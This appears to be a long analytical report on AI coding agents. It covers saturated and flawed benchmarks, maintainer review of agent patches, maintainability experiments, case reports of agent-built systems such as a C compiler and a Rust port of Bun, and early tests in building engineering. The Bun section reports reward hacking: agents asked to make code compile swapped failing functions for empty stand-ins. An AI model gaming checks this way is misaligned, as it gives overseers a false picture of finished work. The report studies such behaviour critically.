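Open-source developers keep a project's code and the history of every change in a *repository*. A user who finds a bug files an *issue*. A developer then submits a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, in a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, merges the patch into the main code or asks for changes.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, reuses this history. The agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it was before the fix. To solve the task, its patch must pass every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch broke anything else.

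In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies have quoted scores on it with most major releases. The best score was 80.9% in February 2026, and by September Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

A score of 97% is suspiciously high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.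 In another, the issue describes one fault, but the tests also check for fixes to two others.

There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%. Opus 5 scored 13 points above that. Lucky guesses may account for some of the passes, but memorization is also a likely explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some tasks. On one task, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's published release notes. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had problems, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

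OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, 18 of which contain private code from start-ups. GPT-5 had the best score at the time, 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this test as well. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 (27.4%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the test. Some of these flaws can raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

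The rise from 23% to 80% is probably still mostly real, because OpenAI found much less sign of memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified. However, in a later summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for the conference ICML, the best models of that time scored just under 45% on public tasks and under 20% on private ones. This gap calls for some caution, because either the private code is harder or models do better on code they may have seen.

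### Larger changes to large systems

Fixing an issue usually takes a few dozen lines of code, but Le and colleagues built 48 larger tasks from the releases of seven Python projects. The agent receives the code of one version and the release notes of the next, and has to make all the changes between them. The human developers edited 21 files per task on average, and 874 tests check the result.

GPT-5.4 solved 25% of these tasks. GPT-5.2, which scores 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, solved 22.9%. The published table also lists scores of 39.6% for GLM-4.7 and 37.5% for GLM-5, two older Z.ai models, but only in one of two harnesses. In the other, they scored 4.2% and 8.3%. The high figures are doubtful because Le and colleagues report that about 64% of the tasks went unsolved by every combination of model and harness, which would cap every score at about 36%.

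An AI judge attributed more than 60% of GPT-5's failures to misreading the release notes, though nobody has checked its verdicts against human ones. The tasks that no agent solved were also larger, combining about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two in the easiest group. The agents had at most 100 model calls per task, which is tight for a whole release. With only 48 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 25% runs from 15% to 39%.

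*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses newer models and much larger systems. It collects 100 enhancement proposals, documents in which a community describes a change it wants and the broad design before anyone writes the code. One proposal, from 2020, was to replace the Python language's parser, the component that works out the structure of a program's text. The proposal explains the new method and the reasons for it, but a developer still has to find everything else in the system that depends on the old parser.

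Each task is based on a change that maintainers merged into a system with at least 50,000 lines of code. The average system has 2.4 million lines, and the average change affects about 5,500 lines in 65 files. Counted the same way, a fix in SWE-bench Verified affects 38 lines. Peng and colleagues also made faulty versions of the human solutions and added tests that catch them.

Opus 5 did best, solving 14% of the tasks in two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, solved no more than 5% in any harness. The low scores reflect large gaps in the work. In Claude Code, Opus 5 fully implemented 26.3% of the proposals' sections and passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour. It stopped after 58 minutes on average, although the limit was six hours.

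The most common reason the agents failed was that they never found some of the code they needed to change. They typically changed some of the right files but missed others in distant parts of the system. Depending on the agent, they edited 37% to 65% of the existing files that the human developers had edited. Some of those omissions may be harmless, since a different but valid design can involve different files.

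Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of the files in the human solution and a description of its interfaces.

| Model and harness | Solved from the proposal | Solved with files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

They conclude that agents have trouble turning an abstract design into a detailed plan. That fits the tool view, in which a person supplies the plan. The extra material may also have helped simply by revealing names that the tests use and an agent could not have guessed, such as `get_annotation`. Even with the plan, the best agent failed two out of three tasks, so finding the right places in the code is only part of the difficulty.

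### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers check for things that tests do not, such as whether a patch duplicates a function the project already has. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

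The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged every one of them years earlier. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

On this scale, the agents' acceptance rate was 24 points below their test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The changes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines.

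The human patches are a demanding comparison because the people who wrote them had usually revised them after reviewers' comments, while the agents had one attempt. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run.

All five models are now at least a year old. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Senior SWE-Bench, which the company Snorkel AI runs. Its basic solve rate counts solutions that pass the behavioural tests. Its "tasteful" solve rate counts only those that also meet a quality standard, which covers unnecessary code and the project's own conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the quality in place of maintainers, and Snorkel says it checked the judging method against human experts.

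Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied in July, each with a tasteful solve rate of 34.7%, or 33 of 95 tasks. Opus 5 produced working solutions for 62.1% of tasks, but 44% of those solutions fell short on quality. Ehrenberg gives no score for human patches. If experienced developers also miss the standard a third of the time, as METR's human patches did when maintainers reviewed them, the models' shortfall is less serious than it looks.

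Opus 5's basic rate was 40% higher than its predecessor's, which implies a rate of about 44% for Opus 4.8. The tasteful rate rose only from 30.5% to 34.7%, so the share of working solutions that also met the quality standard fell from about 69% to 56%. Perhaps the additional tasks that Opus 5 can solve need larger changes, which give reviewers more to object to. METR found a similar pattern, in which acceptance improved about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. It calls this weak evidence because the difference largely disappears when the analysis includes only the leading models.

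### Whether the objections are small

Reviewers often ask for small changes, such as a better name or a shorter function, that an agent can make in minutes, so one could argue that a rejected patch may be nearly as useful as an accepted one. METR partly agrees. It expects that better prompts and a round of feedback would resolve many of the objections, and it does not claim that agents cannot meet the standard.

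METR's data support the argument only in part. The maintainers also rated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 35 points to 24, so nearly finished patches accounted for about a third of it. But the looser rule also raised the human patches' scores, and after adjustment the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

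Many of the other objections were serious. The Decoder points out that maintainers often found that a patch passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had many more patches whose only problem was quality, while Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. If that trend has continued, a larger share of today's objections may be easy to fix.

METR did not send any patches back for revision, so its study cannot show how long the repairs would have taken. METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

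A quick repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. A good reviewer can add more by choosing between patches from different models. Of the tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, only 13 were solved tastefully by all three leading models, but 55 were by at least one. A developer who ran all three and always recognised the best patch would have an acceptable one for 58% of the tasks, compared with 34.7% from any single model.

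### Changing agent-written code again and again

Maintainers insist on tidy code largely because someone will have to change it later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to repeatedly extend code they wrote themselves. Its 36 problems are divided into a total of 196 steps. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later steps add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The agent sees one step at a time and starts each with only its existing code and the new specification.

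No agent completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier steps, on 14.8% of steps. When only the new step's tests counted, it passed 28.1% of steps. Newer models have barely improved on the stricter score, with GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. They first give each function *f* a mass:

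mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and nine with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 200/380, or 53%.

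Erosion increased in 77% of the runs, and the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 human-written Python projects. Instructions to write clean code improved the agents' initial code but did not slow the decline. These figures describe the form of the code and do not show that erosion made the later steps harder, since those steps also had more tests to pass.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, isolated the effect of the code itself by giving an agent the same task on human code and on an agent's code. They removed the contents of certain functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed all the existing tests. The same model then tried to fix the next issue on each version.

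The agents usually did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases, only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64% of the time it was the one on human-written code. The average loss was 4 points for fixing faults and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025 and early 2026.

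In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed sequences of three real changes in 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Across 1,996 such pairs, its solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own code. When the tests of the earlier changes also had to pass, the solve rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

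Nearly all of that loss came from faults the agent had left behind. In 68% of the pairs, its code was already failing earlier tests when the next task began, and the agent ended with everything working in only 1.9% of those. In one project, the agent split a file into lines incorrectly in the first task, then reused the faulty code in the second. When its code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the agent did 2.7 points better than on the developers' code (confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

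The 1.9% was measured under harsh conditions, because the tests were hidden and nobody told the agent that anything was broken. Companies normally keep such tests in the repository, where an agent can run them before submitting its work. Pan and colleagues also used two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may leave fewer faults.

Both experiments suggest that undetected faults do more harm to the next agent than untidy code does, although their results seem to conflict on code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues found that such code could still cause trouble for the next agent, while Pan and colleagues did not. In Patel and colleagues' data, standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which version would cause trouble. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checks its input and handles errors, which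 the existing tests had evidently missed. Their experiment also made the agent rewrite the functions that the next issue concerned, so any such difference was likely to matter.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. It compared clean and untidy versions of six code bases on 33 tasks. Cleaner code did not change whether the agent finished, but the agent went back about a third less often to files it had already edited.

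In all these experiments, an agent also made the later changes. Patel and colleagues did not test people taking over agent-written code, because that would have required recruiting many developers. Untidy code may hinder a person much more than an agent, which can reread a long function in seconds.

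## Reports of large systems built by AI

Agents have written their biggest programs outside these tests. In 2026, engineers published accounts of projects in which AI wrote nearly all the code: a C compiler, a web browser, a replacement for a popular web framework, and a translation of half a million lines of code into another language.

Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can show that a result is possible and how it happened, but not how often to expect it.

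### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust code. It can build a bootable version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families, compile large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

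An ordinary coding agent eventually stops to ask a question or report its progress. Carlini wanted the work to continue without him, so his harness runs this loop for each agent:

1. A script starts a fresh session in an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. The agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so it first reads the instructions and the progress notes that other sessions left.
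2. The agent chooses a task, usually the "next most obvious" problem, and claims it by saving a small file in a shared folder. For example, one file might be called `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claim the same task, Git forces the second to choose another.
3. It edits the code and runs the tests, often only a random 1% or 10% of them, because agents will otherwise spend hours on testing.
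4. It fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, resolves any conflicts and uploads the result. Then it deletes its claim.
5. The session ends and the script starts another. The script has no stopping point, although one agent accidentally shut down its own loop.

Sixteen agents working around the clock for two weeks would put in 5,376 hours, so the average session lasted about 2.7 hours at most. Later sessions continued from the code, notes and test results of earlier ones, so no single session had to keep track of two weeks of work.

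Carlini put most of his effort into the environment the agents worked in. He collected test suites, wrote checks for building open-source programs, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to expose them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block changes that broke existing code. He made the tests print only a few lines, since long output fills an agent's context. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

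While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was effectively one giant task, so all 16 hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini used GCC, a long-established open-source C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and run again. With one faulty file among 1,000, halving the group each time would find it in about ten builds. Each agent could then repair different files.

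The compiler is still incomplete. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still have faults, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. It cannot compile some projects, and the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. In SWE-Marathon, which also includes a C compiler project, a 99% pass rate would count as a failure.

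InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects reactions from other engineers. One objected that a person had to keep redesigning tests and finding workarounds when the agents got stuck. Carlini's account largely supports the objection. He writes that the check on the agents' work must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

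Other critics said the models had trained on the kind of code they were reproducing. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the models could still have learned from such code in training. Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, rejected the comparison between two weeks of AI work and the 37 years people have spent on GCC. InfoQ quotes him as saying that GCC already handled the whole C language of 1987, and that its developers spent the later years keeping up with new language features and hardware.

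Carlini has also given the same project to earlier models, which makes his report more informative than one of a single success. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Some of the improvement may come from the harness, since running agents as a team was new for him.

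### Three more builds

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents had written a web browser, FastRender, with more than a million lines of code.

Next.js is a web framework made by Vercel, a competitor of the website host Cloudflare. Cloudflare wanted a version that would run easily on its own service. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, describes how he produced a replacement called vinext.

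Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it crashed and leaked memory. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there.

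| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Vinext | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | An Anthropic researcher | A Cursor engineer | A Cloudflare manager | Bun's creator |
| Who divided the work | Mostly the agents, each for itself | Planner agents | The manager, with Claude's help | Bun's creator, with Claude's help |
| Main check | Test suites and GCC | Web standards, reference images and the Rust compiler | Tests, many taken from Next.js | Bun's existing tests and AI reviewers |
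| Human steering | New tests and tools when agents got stuck | None during a run | Regular corrections | Monitoring on most days, with changes to the process |
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | Under a week | 11 days |
| Cost of using the models | Just under $20,000 | No figure given | About $1,100 | About $165,000 |
| Use | Research | Research | Version 1.0 since September 2026 | In Claude Code since June 2026 |

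The durations and costs cover only the first build. For Bun, that means the period before Sumner added the new code to the main project.

### Dividing the work among agents

At first, Lin organised Cursor's agents much as Carlini did. All of them had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same one. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three.

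Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human overseers, shows why adding agents would not have helped. If a share *h* of the work has to go through one agent at a time, *N* agents speed it up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/N)

A speed-up of 2 to 3 with 20 agents implies that *h* was between 30% and 47%. Even an unlimited number of agents could then have done only as much work as 2.1 to 3.4 agents. Carlini's agents probably avoided this limit because they claimed tasks in separate files instead of all having to update the same one.

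Lin then let agents read the shared file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked more reliably, but with no one in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks.

Giving the agents different roles solved most of this. Planner agents study the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Worker agents each complete one task without working on the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Lin also tried an agent that checked and combined the others' work, but it caused more delays than it prevented.

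In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says the number of agents peaked at about 2,000. Most of their changes did not conflict, because the planners gave them tasks that rarely overlapped. Lin also allowed small errors into the shared code, since requiring every change to compile would have made the agents wait for one another. He says these errors did not accumulate and that other agents soon fixed them. A screen from the interview appears to show one group of agents using 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours, about six times as many as the whole C compiler project used.

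This is some of the best evidence in these reports for the generalist view, because the agents did the planning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing. The published web standards, which Lin included with the code, may have made that planning easier because they already divide a browser into parts such as page structure, styling and JavaScript.

Sumner planned the Bun port himself, mostly file by file. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then studied how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers for other agents to use. Before translating all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three.

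The full run went wrong within about two minutes. One agent used a Git command that sets aside uncommitted changes, another brought them back, and then one reset the files. Sumner banned such commands and slow ones, and split the agents across four copies of the code, with 16 in each. One agent translated a file, two others checked it for faults, and the process fixed what they found before saving the result.

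The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at that point none of the code compiled. After some reorganisation, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as the next list of tasks. Once the program compiled, the failing tests became the new list. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

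The agents could use each of these lists to see exactly where to work next. This also helps explain why work on the C compiler stalled at the Linux kernel, where 16 agents had only one failure to work on until Carlini used GCC to split it up.

### How much the engineers steered

Nobody can give Cursor's agents new instructions once a run has started, so Lin could only stop them. When he demonstrated the browser to Willison, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. The agents had disabled JavaScript because they were still building support for it.

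The agents had also included other people's code for arranging parts of a page, although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch. Lin had not told them how much they had to write themselves. Someone supervising the work would probably have noticed this early and settled it with a one-sentence instruction. Lin treats the browser as a way to study teams of agents and never intended people to use it.

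Faulkner was much more involved with vinext. He spent a couple of hours with Claude deciding on the architecture and the order of work. He then defined one task at a time and let the AI write both the code and its tests. The code was merged once it passed the tests, and until then the AI received the error messages and tried again. The work took more than 800 sessions.

The AI sometimes confidently built features that did not behave as they do in Next.js, and Faulkner regularly had to correct it. He writes "that was all me" about architecture, priorities and recognising dead ends. Cloudflare's chief technology officer gave a different impression in an interview for Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, saying "no [human] hands have been on the keyboard". Both accounts can be true if people directed the work without typing the code, which is the "agentic engineering" that Narayanan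 and Kapoor consider the professional norm.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the work on Bun and read the agents' output. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked the agents to make every part compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, a form of reward hacking. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

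The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a translated function passed memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust released it immediately. A reviewer caught the error, which could have crashed the program even though the code compiled and looked plausible.

Engineers steered the agents most closely on vinext and Bun, the two systems in everyday use. Four cases are too few to establish that closer steering is why these two are in use. Carlini and Lin also had less reason to finish their systems, because they set out to test agents rather than ship a product.

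### Faults that the tests missed

Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks on each main operating system. The port passed the whole suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, and he says nobody had skipped or deleted a test. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

Several bugs came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but work differently. One such line checked a condition and also updated a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of release versions, so the list was never updated and some web pages stopped reloading properly during development. Another bug arose when an agent used a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would correct it. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects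 exceeded the new limit.

Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version. A person familiar with both languages might also have made the first of those mistakes, so the port seems to have been good for Bun on balance.

Vinext's early faults were more dangerous. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 faults, four of them critical, that its AI scanner found and a researcher confirmed by hand. The worst could give one visitor's request another visitor's login details. The AI had chosen a simple way to move data between parts of the server, and this method passed all the tests because they sent only one request at a time. The double bookings in SWE-Marathon-Ext have a similar cause.

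Vinext also lacked a Next.js rule against sharing a stored reply between users when the request contains login information, so it could show the first user's profile to everyone who asked for the same address. Hacktron says the rule grew out of past incidents and appears in neither the tests nor the documentation. The same difficulty with undocumented behaviour may also have held back the translations in Vals AI's migration test.

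Hacktron sells security scanning and benefits from alarming results. Vercel's chief executive, who posts on X as rauchg, also reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare. But Hacktron and Vercel found some of the same faults independently, and Hacktron published working demonstrations and says Cloudflare fixed the problems. Hacktron also thinks first versions written by people are just as fragile.

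Vinext reached its first beta about 20 weeks after its announcement, according to ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. By late August, Cloudflare recommended it as the default way to run Next.js sites on its hosting service, although Cloudflare's *Next.js* guide still described it as a beta and advised owners of existing sites to check compatibility first. Version 1.0 followed on 28 September, and Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) presents it as the step from AI experiment to production-ready framework.

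The software therefore took about seven months to get from a first version to one that Cloudflare calls ready for production. The first version took less than a week, and the $1,100 covers only that week. The government site CIO.gov was already running on the software in February, so at least one customer accepted it well before the production-ready version.

Some evidence that people use the Bun port comes from outside Anthropic. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files and the version number of a Bun release not yet on Bun's official release list. He concluded that the port was running on millions of devices.

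### Research questions with nothing to copy

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar amount of time for work that had no existing product to imitate. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differs from the data a model was built for. The agents had to write a paper on each question without seeing the original, and the original authors then reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

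Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, which included surveying the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

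People intervened three times, but not in the research itself. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable version of the papers.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the agents' initial ideas sensible and similar to their own, but the agents had abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

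A second AI reviewed the agents' drafts as a conference referee would and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same basic approach.

Specific feedback helps to explain why the large builds succeeded. When a C compiler fails a test, the agent can identify which feature is wrong and check whether it has fixed it. A reviewer who objects that a study's examples look hand-picked has also identified a fault, but fixing it may require redesigning the study. EdgeBench's agents improved with feedback from a judge, and the contrast between compiler tests and reviewer objections suggests that such improvement depends on feedback the agent can act on piece by piece.

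Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. This weakens the objection that the test was unfair because the human authors had worked on their questions for months. The papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced similar results on one of the questions, so the failure was not specific to one model or harness. But Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, too few to show how agents do on research in general. The reviewers were members of the research team, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The team also included Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued for the tool view. It published the expert reviews and part of the underlying material,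 so others can judge at least some of the work.

### Which builds get reported

A company that tries 20 ambitious projects can publish the one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. If only successes are reported, readers will usually see an impressive result, even though nine out of ten attempts fail on average. Kirgis and colleagues make the same objection to companies that submit AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

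Both Faulkner and Sumner write that they did not expect their projects to work. That makes the successes more surprising, but it is unclear what they would have published if the projects had failed. Sumner had given himself a week to test the idea, and after a failure he might have said nothing and gone back to fixing bugs in Zig. Carlini's record of the models that failed at the same task is valuable because such failures usually go unreported.

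A developer's first announcement can also make a disappointing result look like a success. Techzine's *Cloudflare builds AI-driven alternative to Next.js* says critics found Cloudflare's presentation of an earlier AI-built project, a server for the chat system Matrix, too ambitious. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* points out that even with vinext, Cloudflare waited until halfway through the announcement to warn that the software was experimental.

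Three of the four engineers work for companies that sell the AI they used. Carlini and Sumner are at Anthropic, and Lin is at Cursor. Cloudflare, the fourth engineer's employer, was a customer of Anthropic in this case, but vinext is meant to bring business to its hosting service. All four projects have public code, so outsiders can check what the software does, as Hacktron and Willison did. It is harder for them to check how much a person had to help, which matters more for deciding whether the AI is a tool or an autonomous generalist.

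The claims about saved labour are also estimates. Sumner thinks the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year, but says the team would never have done it by hand because they would have had to stop all other work. The agents therefore made a new project worth attempting, which is a real benefit but different from taking over work the team was already doing.

All four projects had existing programs or standards to follow. C has had compilers for decades, browsers have published standards, and vinext and the new Bun each copy one particular program. Faulkner is unusually open about how much this helped, crediting Next.js's documentation, its thousands of tests and the fact that its features appear throughout the model's training data. He also had Vite, an existing tool that prepares a site's code for browsers, and he writes that it handled the hard parts. He thinks the project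 would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing or if the model had not been good enough.

A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) argues that Cloudflare could not have built vinext "without Next's very own tests". That is probably right, and it applies even more strongly to Bun, whose developers had spent five years writing the program and deciding, test by test, what it should do before the agents translated it in 11 days. Another commenter credits Vite's human developers with the real achievement because "95% of vinext is pure Vite", but this seems to misread Faulkner, who was explaining that little of the code is specific to Cloudflare.

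## Building design and mechanical engineering on a computer

A compiler or a test often reports a programming mistake within seconds, and the agents that wrote the C compiler and translated Bun relied on thousands of these reports. An engineer who draws a beam 20 centimetres too low gets no such report. Another engineer may notice the mistake while planning a duct through the same space, or a crew may discover it on site when the duct does not fit.

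Building design and mechanical engineering convey much of their information through geometry. A note on a drawing can be sensible but still wrong because the line beside it leads to a different pipe. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) attributes many construction delays to inconsistencies that arise as architects and engineers write and revise drawings and related documents.

Checking a design is also harder. A simulator can calculate the stresses in a bracket, but only for the loads and materials that someone has entered. Other questions need an experienced person's judgment, and for many buildings a licensed engineer or architect has to take responsibility for the design.

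An agent that does this work delivers a file, such as a drawing, a 3D model or a set of simulation results. Getting people or robots to build from it is a separate problem.

### Eight completed engineering projects

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi et al., 2026) compares agents with engineers on eight projects that the engineers had already completed. Five involve operating buildings, for example by shifting energy use to other hours. The other three are modeling a heat pump, predicting how many people will be in a building the next day, and collecting weather data.

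The agents used three Claude 5.5 models and three GPT-5.6 models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They worked without human help in 414 runs, which cost about $253 in total. Each project came in up to three versions:

1. The engineer's original request, written as if to a colleague.
2. A structured request, written after a language model had questioned the engineer about everything that was unclear.
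3. The structured request together with the engineer's advice on how to do the work.

A scoring program gave each result 0 to 100 points, and a run succeeded if it delivered every required file and met every passing threshold. With structured requests, agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84. An average run took 9 minutes and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 hours of work per project.

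The six-point gap probably understates the engineers' lead on most projects. They scored only 27 on one project, fitting a model of a building's heat flow to measurements, and 56 on the occupancy forecast. Jiang and colleagues explain that the thresholds on these two were close to the engineers' own results. To average 84 overall, the engineers must have averaged about

(8 × 84 − 27 − 56) / 6 ≈ 98

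on the other six. The agents matched or beat the engineers on both low-scoring projects, so the same calculation gives them at most about 90 on the other six. The gap there is therefore at least eight points.

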